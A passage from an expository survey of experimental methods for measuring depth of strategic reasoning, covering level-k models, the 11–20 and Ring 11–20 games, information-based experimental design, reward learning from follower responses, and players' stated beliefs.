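The list of types may be incomplete, however. Jin describes a check that Costa-Gomes and Crawford used, in which the analyst treats each subject's sequence of choices as a possible type. If several subjects match each other better than they match any type on the list, they may share a way of thinking that the analyst has overlooked. Jin used a version of this check to find the 17 people who avoided zeros.

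Exact guesses are also evidence of how deeply a player reasons only if the player calculates exactly. A player who reasons two steps but rounds 455 to 450 will look like someone who has no clear type or makes small errors.

### The 11–20 money request game

Arad and Rubinstein made the calculations as easy as possible in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012). Players receive the amount they request, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Alaoui and Penta later adapted this game.

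A level-0 player requests 20, the natural anchor, and players at each higher level request one less, down to 11 at level 9. With a bonus of 20, the best reply to 11 is 20, so a level-10 player makes the same request as a level-0 player.

The level-1 choice doesn't depend much on the anchor. If level 0 chooses at random, each number has a 1 in 10 chance of earning the bonus except 20, which can't earn it. A request of 19 is then worth 19 + 2 = 21 on average, which is more than the 20 from requesting 20. Both obvious anchors therefore give the same sequence of choices from level 1 up.

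Jin reports that Arad and Rubinstein found that people mostly used no more than three steps. They concluded that low expectations of others' reasoning must be the cause, since repeatedly subtracting 1 is easy. This is plausible, but people can find the arithmetic easy and still find it hard to think about what others think. The easy arithmetic makes a low *c* less likely but doesn't rule it out.

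A single request is ambiguous, because the equilibrium also involves several different numbers. With a bonus of 20, players in equilibrium choose at random with these probabilities:

| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Each of these requests is worth 20 on average. For example, 17 earns the bonus 15 percent of the time, so it is worth 17 + 3. Someone who requests 17 may be at level 3 or may be playing the equilibrium. A whole group is easier to interpret, since in equilibrium half of the requests would be 15 or 16.

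Goeree, Louis and Zhang raised an objection based on variants of the game with different payoffs. The level-*k* model's predictions depend only on which reply is best, not on how much better it is than the others. If an experimenter changes the payoffs without changing any best reply, the shares of people at each level should stay the same.

For example, suppose the ten requests become ten boxes in a row. The first box pays 20, the second 19, and so on down to 11, and a player gets the bonus of 20 for choosing the box immediately after the opponent's. If the fourth and last boxes swap payments, the fourth pays 11 instead of 17. Choosing it is still the best reply to an opponent who chooses the third box, because it pays 31 with the bonus. A level-3 player should therefore choose the fourth box in both versions.

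But suppose a player thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the opponent will choose the third box. The fourth box is then worth 17 + 8 = 25 in the original version. In the new version it is worth 11 + 8 = 19, which is less than the 20 that the first box gives for certain. If many people stop choosing the fourth box after the change, they chose it in the original version partly because they risked little by doing so.

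The same concern applies to Alaoui and Penta's larger bonuses. When the bonus grows, people who are unsure what the opponent will do have more reason to risk choosing a low number, even if they reason no further than before. The results are therefore good evidence that incentives affect choices, but less clear evidence that people reasoned further.

### Ring 11–20

Zhang and Sarkar combined the ring with the money request game. Five players sit in a ring, and each names a whole number from 1 to 20. A player's payoff is:

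- the number they name,
- plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number,
- plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's number.

A level-*k* player believes that both neighbours are at level *k* − 1 and so expects the same number, *n*, from each of them. Only three replies are worth considering. Naming *n* − 3 earns the larger bonus and pays *n* + 7 in total. Naming *n* + 7 earns the smaller bonus and pays *n* + 10, but is possible only if *n* is 13 or less. Naming 20 pays 20 even without a bonus.

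When *n* is 14 or more, *n* − 3 is therefore best, because it pays at least 21. When *n* is 11, 12 or 13, *n* + 7 is best, because it also pays at least 21 and beats *n* − 3 by 3. Starting from an anchor of 20, the levels are:

| Level | Expects from both neighbours | Names | Payoff if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
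| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |

A level-10 player expects 13 and names 20, which starts the cycle again. The numbers 11 to 20 form a circle, and each level's choice is three places back from the previous level's. Since 3 and 10 have no common factor, the choices cover all ten numbers before repeating.

The jumps from 11 to 18 and from 12 to 19 help the experimenter detect players who extend a pattern instead of working through each level. In the original 11–20 game, a player who notices that each level subtracts 1 can find the level-7 request without working through the levels in between. In Ring 11–20, a player who keeps subtracting 3 gets 20, 17, 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2, and the last three numbers match no level.

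Noise affects some levels much more than others. The "payoff if right" column shows how much a player gains over the guaranteed 20. A level-1 player gains 7 by naming 17, but a level-3 player gains only 1 by naming 11, and a level-4 player gains only 1 by naming 18. With logit noise and a precision of 1, a level-3 player names 11 only about 2.7 times as often as 20. The level-3 player's most common mistake is therefore to name 20, which the experimenter will count as level 0.

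#### Changing the anchor

Each level from 0 to 9 corresponds to a different number, so the game meets Zhang and Sarkar's condition for telling depths apart. This holds only if the anchor is 20. They chose 20 because they assumed that a naive player takes the bonuses for granted and so names the highest number.

If the anchor is 14 instead, the sequence becomes 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, 20, 17. An action of 17, which was level 1 from an anchor of 20, is now level 9. Because the sequence goes around a circle, every number from 11 to 20 fits every level from 0 to 9 for some anchor. If the anchor could be any of those numbers, one action reveals nothing about which of these levels the player is at.

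In this respect the game is worse than the 2/3 guessing game, where a guess of 22.2 at least ruled out level 4.

Assuming that level 0 chooses at random from 1 to 20 is much more common than assuming an anchor of 14, but it also causes trouble. Naming 17 then has a 1 in 20 chance of earning each bonus, so it is worth an average of 17 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 17.65. Naming 20 can earn only the smaller bonus and is worth an average of 20.15. A level-1 player therefore names 20, a level-2 player names 17, and each later choice also shifts up one level. In the original 11–20 game, the same change of anchor made no difference.

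The action at each level also depends on what the player values. If someone values the bonuses at half their face value, 17 is still the best reply to 20, since 17 + 5 is more than 20. But the best reply to 17 is now 20, because 14 + 5 is only 19. The sequence becomes 20, 17, 20, 17 and so on, so 17 could come from any odd level.

Having a player take another position doesn't help as it did in Kneeland's games, because all five positions are the same. When Zhang and Sarkar describe the opponents to a language model, they deal with both problems by telling it how a naive opponent behaves and that the aim is to maximise the payoff. With human players, an experimenter would also need evidence that they accepted the description and the aim.

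## Choosing the game or opponent that reveals most

The designers of ring games and money request games looked for payoffs that would lead players who reason to different depths to choose different actions. An experimenter can also calculate in advance how much each candidate game is likely to reveal, then run the one expected to reveal most.

The calculation needs a measure of uncertainty. If the experimenter gives the possible explanations of a player's behaviour the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

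*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

The uncertainty *H* is 1 bit when two explanations are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. After seeing a choice, the experimenter updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and recalculates *H*. The expected information of a game is the average drop in *H* over the choices the player might make.

Suppose an experimenter knows that a player of Safe or Risky has *v* = 3 and makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, and thinks the player is equally likely to be at depth 1 or depth 2. A depth-1 player expects the opponent to choose L half the time. When R is dominant for the opponent, a depth-1 player intends to pick Risky and a depth-2 player intends to pick Safe. Seeing Safe raises the probability of depth 2 from 50 to 90 percent, and seeing Risky does the same for depth 1. *H* falls from 1 to 0.47 in both cases, so the game's expected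 information is 0.53 bits. A second choice in the same game adds only 0.21 bits on average, because less uncertainty remains.

When L is dominant, both players mean to pick Risky, so their choices reveal nothing about depth. But the ranking of the two games reverses if the depth-1 player has *v* = 1.5, because that player then picks Safe in both games, while the depth-2 player with *v* = 3 picks Safe in the first and Risky in the second.

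| The two rival explanations | Information when R is dominant | Information when L is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 with *v* = 3, depth 2 with *v* = 3 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Depth 1 with *v* = 1.5, depth 2 with *v* = 3 | 0 | 0.53 bits |

An experimenter who doesn't know *v* might treat all three explanations as equally likely. A single choice in either game then yields 0.48 bits about which explanation is right, but only 0.13 bits about depth, because much of what the experimenter learns is about *v*. Observing one choice in each of the two games yields 0.39 bits about depth, more than double the figure for one game. This is because a choice of Safe when R is dominant leaves two main explanations with different depths, and the other game distinguishes between them. Scoring games one at a time can therefore undervalue a good pair.

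### When the true explanation is missing

Suppose the experimenter considers only the first pair of rivals in the table, both with *v* = 3, and so uses the calculation to choose the game with R dominant. But the player is at depth 1 with *v* = 1.5, and in 20 rounds picks Safe 18 times and Risky twice. Each Safe multiplies the odds on depth 2 by nine and each Risky divides them by nine, so the experimenter wrongly favours depth 2 by nearly two quadrillion to one.

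The experimenter can't detect the mistake from the data, because a depth-2 player should pick Safe 90 percent of the time and this player did. The game with L dominant would have exposed the error quickly, since a depth-2 player with *v* = 3 would mostly pick Risky there and this player would mostly pick Safe. But the experimenter's calculation rated that game as worthless because both explanations on the list make the same prediction in it.

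El-Gamal and Palfrey (1996), in *Economical experiments*, proposed a procedure for adding new models as the experiments proceed. The experimenter chooses the most informative game for the current models, collects data until only one model has reasonable odds, and then adds new models to compare with it. El-Gamal and Palfrey argued that the experimenter need not return to the rejected models, because a model with low odds among a few alternatives will have even lower odds among many.

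This is right about models, provided that adding a rival model doesn't change the relative weights the experimenter gave the old ones beforehand, but it is easy to read too much into it. In the example above, the data rule out "depth 1 with *v* = 3" but not depth 1 in general.

### The Stop-Go game

El-Gamal and Palfrey tried their procedure on a game with two players and two possible states, *a* and *b*. State *a* occurs with probability *π*. Player 1 knows the state and chooses Stop or Go. Stop pays both players 1. If Player 1 chooses Go, Player 2 chooses Left or Right without knowing the state.

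| State and Player 2's choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, Left | 0 | 2 |
| *a*, Right | *A* | 0 |
| *b*, Left | 2 | 0 |
| *b*, Right | 0 | *A* |

The experimenter chooses *π* and *A*. El-Gamal and Palfrey compared three models of behaviour. In the first, players are in equilibrium, so Player 2 works out what Go implies about the state. In the second, Player 2 infers nothing from Go, and everyone knows this. In the third, players form expectations from what earlier opponents did. The second model describes a familiar limit on reasoning about other people, though none of the three is a level-*k* model.

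With *π* = 0.5 and *A* above 2, the payoffs show how the choice of *A* matters. A Player 2 who learns nothing from Go expects 1 from Left and *A*/2 from Right, and so picks Right. Player 1 therefore goes in state *a* and stops in state *b*. In equilibrium, Player 1 always goes in state *a* but also goes in state *b* with probability 2/*A*, and Player 2 picks Left half the time. Leaving errors aside, the two models make these predictions about Player 1 in state *b*:

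| *A* | Chance of Go in equilibrium | Chance of Go if Player 2 learns nothing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 2 | Almost 100% | 0% |
| 3.33 | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 33% | 0% |

So the smallest prize separates these two models best. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, reached the same answer for all three models by computer. They scored each design by how strongly its data should favour the first model over the others if the first model is true. This score has no upper limit, so it can't be compared with a fall in uncertainty. In Safe or Risky with R dominant, the score is 2.54 bits, while the fall in uncertainty is 0.53 bits.

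Even this small game is hard to analyse exhaustively. Five pairs playing three rounds can produce about 35 trillion sets of results, and each model has unknown parameters, such as how often players err. Balietti and colleagues needed about 72 hours on a computing cluster to analyse a simpler version with only two players. They then used a search algorithm to choose which designs to examine, and simulated 10,000 sets of results for each, with parameters drawn at random. This took about an hour on a laptop. The best design had *π* = 0.5 and *A* as close to 2 as possible.

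They also asked 811 researchers, mostly economists, which design would best separate the models. Only 55 completed the survey, and they disagreed widely and reported little confidence. Their most common suggestion was *π* = 0.5 with *A* = 6, which has the right probability but the most expensive prize allowed.

In January 2018, Balietti and colleagues ran five designs online with 14 people in each. Three of them were the experts' favourite, El-Gamal and Palfrey's original with *A* = 3.33, and the computer's choice. The models' odds diverged most in the original and the computer's choice. The equilibrium model did best overall, but with *A* = 6 the model in which players learn from earlier opponents did better.

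Balietti and colleagues then added a fourth model, in which players tend to repeat whatever has worked before. It beat the other three in all five designs. Players who do this have no expectations about their opponent, so the evidence for equilibrium reasoning had depended on leaving this model out. The researchers present the model as a response to the data, but the survey sent to the experts the month before had already described it. This makes the result a little more convincing, because they didn't invent the model to fit what they saw.

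The experiment was small, however, with at most 21 plays of the game per design. With three rounds, players also had at most two earlier results to learn from, so the learning model's success is surprising. The published article, *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2020), still concludes that reinforcement learning fits best, and reports that the computer's design needed significantly less data than the experts' to tell the models apart.

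The best design also has a practical flaw. With *A* at exactly 2, a Player 2 who learns nothing from Go no longer prefers Right, and equilibrium no longer determines how often Player 1 chooses Go. The sharp predictions hold only when *A* is slightly larger. Balietti and colleagues acknowledge that people can't tell 2.000 from 2.001, so they ran the experiment with *A* = 2. A search for the greatest difference between models will tend to find such borderline cases, because modeled players who always take the better option respond fully to a difference that real people would never notice.

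Researchers have applied the same approach to other models and games. *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games* (El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1991) had already used sequential sampling to compare two models of learning in repeated games. *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior* (Yang, Leqi and colleagues, 2019) designs games that diagnose psychological traits by maximising the expected information between trait and behaviour. It uses a lower bound on this information, so under the model each game is at least as informative as its bound.

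### Trying the analysis on simulated players

Before paying anyone to play, an experimenter can check whether the planned analysis would work by testing parameter recovery. This involves simulating players whose depth of reasoning, utilities and precision are known, analysing their choices as if they came from real people, and comparing the estimates with the true values.

Suppose the simulated players in Safe or Risky all have *v* = 3 and err 10 percent of the time. When R is dominant, classifying each player by the majority of five choices gives the wrong depth less than 1 percent of the time. If L is dominant instead, the odds stay at fifty-fifty even after a thousand choices, so the simulation shows that the design can't work.

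In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a level-2 player with a higher precision can defect exactly as often as a level-1 player. An analyst who estimated depth and precision together from simulated choices would therefore often get the wrong pair, however many choices each player made. Fixing the precision in advance would make the depth estimates look much better, but only because the simulation and the analysis would then assume the same precision.

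For the same reason, a successful recovery doesn't show that the list of explanations is complete. A harder test is to simulate players that the analysis does not allow for. Jin did this by simulating random choosers in Kneeland's ring games. In Safe or Risky, the experimenter could add depth-1 players with *v* = 1.5 to the simulation. An analysis that assumes *v* = 3 would classify almost all of them as depth 2 after 20 choices, and the experimenter would discover this misclassification before collecting real data.

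Balietti and colleagues repeated their search 200 times for each of three sample sizes, and it found the same best design every time. This shows that the search is reliable, but not that the game it found can recover how often players err or how fast they learn.

### Choosing tasks to learn a reward

Someone who wants to learn a reward function can also choose the task instead of just watching. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied this in 2017 under the name repeated inverse reinforcement learning. A learner acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, and the person also has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks. When the learner acts in a way the person would not have chosen, the person demonstrates what they would have done.

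The two-town example shows why changing the task helps. A person who always chooses town A reveals only that A is worth at least as much as B, however many times the choice is repeated. Suppose the learner knows that A's advantage is between 0 and 8 a day and can add a known daily bonus to town B. If the person still chooses A when the bonus is 4, A's advantage is at least 4. If they switch to B, it is at most 4. The learner next tries a bonus of 6 if the person stayed with A, or 2 if they switched, and keeps halving the range in this way. After ten choices, the range is less than 0.01 wide.

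This assumes that the person makes no errors. A mistake in the first choice sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later choices can't correct it unless the learner repeats some earlier tasks. The learner must also be right about how much the person values the bonus, which is again the problem of relating money to utility. If the person values every bonus at twice what the learner assumes, the learner will report half of A's true advantage.

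Rolland and colleagues' work with several environments showed that changing where actions lead can serve the same purpose as adding a bonus. In a game, the learner can also change how the opponent plays.

### Choosing how the opponent plays

Bergerault and colleagues study a leader who wants to learn a follower's reward. In each round the leader commits to a policy, which may be random, and the follower responds to it. For instance, rangers may patrol one part of a park 70 percent of the time and another part 30 percent, and a poacher who knows this decides where to go. If the follower's reward is *r*(*a*, *b*) when the leader takes action *a* and the follower takes action *b*, then

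P(*b*) is proportional to exp(*λ* × average of *r*(*a*, *b*) over the leader's actions)

The follower's choices depend on the rewards only through these averages. Against a single policy, the leader can therefore learn only the differences between the averages, however many rounds they play.

Take two possible followers. Each row gives the follower's rewards for one action of the leader.

| | Follower X picks 1 | Follower X picks 2 | Follower Y picks 1 | Follower Y picks 2 |
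|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

X wants to match the leader and Y wants to do the opposite. If the leader plays each action half the time, both actions are worth 1 on average to both followers. X and Y then behave identically, although their goals are opposed. Any other policy separates them, and a pure one does so best. With *λ* = 1 and the two followers equally likely beforehand, one response gives the leader this much information:

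| How often the leader plays 1 | X picks 1 | Y picks 1 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 100% | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

This ambiguity can lower the leader's payoff. Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower picks 1, and has only seen responses to the fifty-fifty policy. The best policy is to always play 1 against X and always play 2 against Y. The leader earns 0.88 on average after guessing the follower correctly, and 0.12 after guessing wrong. For any policy, the shortfalls from 0.88 against X and Y add up to 0.76, so at least one is 0.38 or more.

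For any single leader policy, including the fifty-fifty one, Bergerault and colleagues construct two followers who respond to it identically but require opposite policies from the leader. They prove that no method using only responses to that policy can guarantee a small shortfall against both followers with a probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

One policy is sometimes enough. If the leader knows that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and the follower has many actions, responses to one policy may determine all the weights. With *d* unknown weights, the follower needs at least *d* + 1 actions, because the responses provide one fewer independent number than there are actions. X and Y have two actions and four unknown rewards, so one policy can't determine their rewards.

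But the leader doesn't need to know all four rewards. Adding 100 to both of X's rewards in the top row would not change how X responds to any policy. X's responses depend only on the difference between its rewards for actions 1 and 2 in each row, and its responses to any two different policies are enough to determine those two differences. Bergerault and colleagues use the term strategic identifiability for this weaker aim of learning only enough about the reward to choose a good policy against a follower who will respond to it.

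#### An algorithm that chooses policies

Their algorithm learns the *d* weights in stages. In a warm-up phase, the leader plays a spread of policies worked out in advance. After that, each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the weights that make the follower's responses so far most likely.
2. Find the policy whose next response should add most to what the leader knows, giving more credit for the combinations of weights that earlier responses have left most uncertain.
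3. Play that policy once and record the response.

The measure in the second step is Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability of a response changes when the weights change slightly. For a follower with two actions, it is largest when the follower is indifferent between them. The fifty-fifty policy always leaves both X and Y indifferent, but every response to it concerns the same quantity, the sum of the follower's preferences in the two rows. After a few such responses, the algorithm gives higher scores to policies that show how the preferences differ between rows.

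Bergerault and colleagues measure error by the leader's shortfall, compared with the best the leader could have earned by knowing the follower's reward. After a long enough warm-up and *K* further rounds, the shortfall is, with high probability, at most of order

*d*/√*K*

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the bound.

They also prove a limit on how well any method can do. In their hard case, the leader has *d* actions and the follower slightly favours just one of them. The leader can earn more by playing that action, but has to find out which it is. Rounds spent testing one action are not available for testing the others, so after *K* rounds there is always some action that the leader has tested too little to notice a small preference. The shortfall for at least one possible follower is then on average at least

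*R*√(*d*/*K*)/44

where *R* is the largest reward the leader can get, *d* is at least 32 and *K* at least 4*d*.

The two results scale the same way with the number of rounds, *K*, but differently with the number of weights, *d*. With 100 weights and 10,000 rounds, *d*/√*K* is 1 and √(*d*/*K*) is 0.1, before any constants. Bergerault and colleagues also state a bound of order √(*d*/*K*) for the average shortfall, which would close this gap. But they derive it from the first bound, which is proportional to *d*, and averaging doesn't obviously remove the extra factor of √*d*.

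The warm-up can be very long, because its length grows with *λS* · e^(2*λS*), where *S* is the largest size the weights can have. Raising *λS* from 1 to 5 makes the required warm-up about 15,000 times as long. A follower who almost never errs gives nearly the same response every time, which reveals the order of the averages but very little about the distances between them. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

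Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated park with rangers and poachers. Over 50 runs, it roughly matched or beat leaders who picked policies at random and methods that learned from rangers already playing an equilibrium. The learned rewards were also useful when the rangers' goals changed, such as when a different part of the park became more important to protect.

The simulated poachers behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed. They knew the patrol policy, had a known precision and responded to each round as if it were the only one. A real poacher who realised the rangers were learning from his choices might avoid his favourite area for a while so that they would leave it unguarded later.

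### Rewards that remain compatible with play

Leaders can't always choose the policies they learn from, and an analyst watching two other people play can't choose them at all. Some researchers therefore try to describe the identified set for rewards, which contains every reward function that fits the observed play.

Bergerault and colleagues report a result by Freihaut and Ramponi, who studied inverse reinforcement learning with several players: an observer sometimes can't tell from these sets whether the players are cooperating or competing. For example, suppose the leader has the same rewards as follower X, and both players choose each action half the time. If the follower is X, the two want the same outcomes, but if the follower is Y, their rewards always add up to 2, so whatever one gains the other loses. In both cases each player is doing as well as possible given what the other does,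 and an observer would see the same play.

More data of this kind only make the estimate of the set more accurate. According to Bergerault and colleagues, Barbara and colleagues (2026) worked out how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the set to a given accuracy. They measure accuracy by the largest distance from any reward in either the true or the estimated set to the nearest reward in the other. An estimate that is perfectly accurate by this measure can still contain both X and Y.

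According to Bergerault and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that noisy play is more informative than play in an exact Nash equilibrium. Skalse and colleagues found a similar result for a single player.

#### Acting on an incomplete answer

When the set still contains several rewards, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the action whose worst result across those rewards is least bad. They note that most existing methods instead choose one reward arbitrarily and treat it as correct.

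The leader has only seen responses to the fifty-fifty policy and earns 1 whenever the follower picks 1. If the leader assumes the follower is X and always plays 1, the shortfall is 0.76 if the follower is really Y. Continuing to play fifty-fifty limits the shortfall to 0.38 whether the follower is X or Y.

When the aim is to report a reward function rather than choose a policy, the same rule can select a reward that no longer fits the evidence. If X and Y are the only candidates, the reward with the smallest worst-case error is 1 everywhere, halfway between them, even though the analyst knows that the follower isn't indifferent. This compromise is sensible if the analyst only wants to limit numerical error, but it misdescribes the follower's goals.

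Lazzati and Metelli define the uninformativeness of evidence for a given purpose as the worst-case loss that remains under the best choice. This suggests ranking games by how much they would reduce that loss instead of by how many bits of information they would yield. The two rankings can disagree. For example, a game might reveal a lot about how much a poacher likes an area that rangers could never reach, yet leave the rangers' best patrol unchanged.

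### Learning the prize before the depth

In Bergerault and colleagues' setup, followers know the leader's policy before they respond, so they don't have to predict anything and their depth of reasoning can't affect what they do. An experimenter who wants to measure depth can first use the same setup to learn a player's utilities.

In Safe or Risky, a player who picks Safe whichever action is dominant for the opponent may be at depth 1 or may have *v* below 1. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by adding a round in which the player knows that the opponent will play L. The player doesn't have to predict the opponent's action in that round, and so picks Risky only if *v* is above 1. Leaving errors aside, someone who picks Risky there but Safe in the other two rounds must be at depth 1.

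The experimenter can find *v* more exactly by announcing other probabilities. A player told that L has probability *q* should switch from Safe to Risky when *q* passes 1/*v*, which is 1/3 if *v* = 3 and 2/3 if *v* = 1.5. Because these rounds involve the same kind of gamble as the original game, the *v* measured this way also reflects any dislike of risk, which the money payments alone would not show. The experimenter still has to assume that the player believes the announced probabilities, and that the prize is worth as much to the player against an opponent with a known policy as against one who is free to choose.

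## Evidence besides the chosen action

Telling a player how likely the opponent is to play L removes doubt about what the player expects, but it replaces the expectation the player would have worked out alone, which an experimenter measuring depth wants to know. The experimenter can instead avoid influencing the player's expectations and observe something besides the choice, such as what players say they expect, which payoffs they look at, how they explain their choices or how long they take.

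Let *y* be this second observation. Two explanations that assign the same probability to every action *a* can still assign different values to P(*a*, *y*), the probability of seeing *a* and *y* together. If they do, they are no longer observationally equivalent. But the experimenter has to assume something about how *y* depends on the player's thinking.

Suppose two players with *v* = 3 both pick Safe when R is dominant for the opponent. One says the opponent has a 1/4 chance of playing L, and the other says the opponent is certain to play R. If each told the truth and acted on that belief, the first could be a level-1 player who thinks naive opponents seldom play L, while the second fits level 2 or above.

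### Asking players what they expect

Experimenters usually pay for accurate reports, often with a quadratic scoring rule. For example, a player who reports probability *r* for L might earn 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if the opponent plays L and 1 − *r*² dollars if the opponent plays R. Someone who thinks L has a 1/4 chance earns 81 cents on average by reporting 1/4, and 75 cents by reporting either 0 or 1/2. An honest report earns the most on average, but a report of 1/2 earns 75 cents whichever action the opponent plays. A level-2 player who dislikes risk may therefore report a probability closer to 1/2, which is what a level-1 player would report if the anchor is an opponent who chooses at random.

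David Gill and Yaroslav Rosokha used reports of this kind in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*. In their experiment, 394 Purdue University students each played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. Each player earned 25 if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group, if both cooperated.

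At the start of each game, students picked one of ten strategies, and the computer played it for them. The list included Always Defect, Always Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, students also estimated what percentage of the others would choose each strategy. The model's level-0 player picks each of the ten with equal probability, so a level-1 player expects 10 percent for each. A level-2 player expects the strategies that a level-1 player would choose.

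Two students in the group with the lowest reward for cooperation both chose Always Defect. One was certain that everyone else would too. A level-1 player in that group would choose Always Defect, so this student's belief fits level 2. The other student expected half of the opponents to choose Always Defect and half to choose a strategy that punishes each defection twice, a belief far from both level 1 and level 2. Without the students' reported beliefs, Gill and Rosokha could not have distinguished the two from each other or from a level-1 player.

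Few people report exactly what a model predicts, so the researchers allowed an error tolerance *η*, measured as a share of payoff:

- A strategy passes if, given the student's stated beliefs, it earns at least 1 − *η* of what the best strategy would earn.
- Beliefs pass for level 1 if, supposing that the ten strategies really were equally common, they would earn at least 1 − *η* of the payment for reporting 10 percent each.
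- Beliefs pass for level 2 if they come equally close to some mixture of strategies that a level-1 player might choose, allowing that player the same tolerance.

When *η* is near zero, hardly anyone fits either level, and when it is large, most people fit both. Gill and Rosokha chose the value that put the most students in exactly one level, which was 0.113 in the first game and 0.118 in the last.

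| Strategy and beliefs fit | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even with data on beliefs, a third of the students remained ambiguous in the first game and a quarter in the last. The tolerance is also looser than it sounds, since under the standard form of the scoring rule, someone who expects 43 percent of opponents to choose Always Defect and divides the rest equally among the other nine strategies still counts as having level-1 beliefs in the first game.

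To assign the ambiguous students, Gill and Rosokha lowered the tolerance *η* until each student's beliefs fitted only one level. This put 41.6 percent at level 1 and 27.7 percent at level 2 in the first game, and 28.9 and 37.1 percent in the last. The reassignment reversed the order among beginners, for whom level 2 had been more common than level 1. Level 2 became more common with experience under both rules, and also when the researchers ignored the tolerance and assigned everyone to the nearer level. Students who did better on a test of completing visual patterns were also more likely to be at level 2 than level 1.

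The tolerance makes the classification as decisive as possible, but not necessarily correct. The researchers also considered no level above 2, because they thought more steps of reasoning were implausible with ten strategies to compare.

Even so, using the beliefs prevented a serious mistake. After the reassignment, 84 percent of level-2 students chose Always Defect in the first game when mutual cooperation paid 32, and none did when it paid 48. An experimenter who treated Always Defect as a sign of a particular depth would have drawn opposite conclusions about the same kind of player at the two payoffs.

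### When beliefs and choices disagree

All of this assumes that people act on the beliefs they report. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-player games with three actions per player and say what they expected their opponents to do. On average, people failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with about two thirds for someone choosing at random.

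People's stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. An experimenter could therefore assign the same person a higher level of reasoning based on their stated beliefs than based on their choices.

Suppose a player of Safe or Risky says that L has a 1/5 chance but picks Risky. If *v* = 3, Risky is worth only 0.6 and the choice looks like a mistake. Perhaps the player chose without considering the opponent's payoffs and noticed them only when asked for a prediction. But the player may instead value the prize at more than 5, which would make Risky the right choice. A stated belief is therefore much less useful when the experimenter doesn't know the player's utility.

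In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) asked people how they valued the outcomes and what they expected the other player to do. Even then, only just over half of the choices were best responses, so mistaken assumptions about utility probably don't explain most of the mismatch between expectations and choices.

The rate of best responses to stated beliefs varies between experiments. Rey-Biel (2009) reports in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* that the rate was 67.2 percent in ten games of the same size. Wolff and Folli (2024) point out that earlier studies used games of different complexity. They also argue that people who are unsure what to believe give unstable reports and make choices that don't fit them. For instance, with *v* = 3, a player who wavers between a 20 and a 50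 percent chance of L might have the lower figure in mind when picking Safe and state the higher one afterwards, though neither is the player's single true belief.

Gill and Rosokha's results contradict these findings less sharply than it may seem. In their first game, only about a quarter of the students chose the exact best response to their beliefs, but about half chose a strategy that earned at least 95 percent as much. Many small departures from the best response therefore fall within the error tolerance. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker instead assumed that a hidden belief drives the choice and that people report it with error. Gill and Rosokha explain that they could not estimate hidden beliefs this way because they had only two reports per student and the students were learning between them.

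#### Does asking change the choice?

Asking players about their opponent may prompt them to think about the opponent. In the project that led to their 2008 article, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker varied whether people stated beliefs or chose actions first, and asking for beliefs first had mostly insignificant effects.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking for beliefs changed how people played a repeated version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, but only in the early periods and only among players whose own payoffs were strongly lopsided. These limits are somewhat reassuring for research on learning, but less so for research on depth, which relies on early choices because later ones also reflect experience. Friedenberg and Kneeland had a similar worry about asking people for beliefs about beliefs, and relied on choices instead.

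In the first game, Gill and Rosokha kept the question about beliefs from influencing students' choices by asking it without warning, after students had committed to a strategy. The choice could still have influenced the beliefs they reported. Someone who has just chosen Always Defect may say that others will do the same because it makes the choice look sensible.

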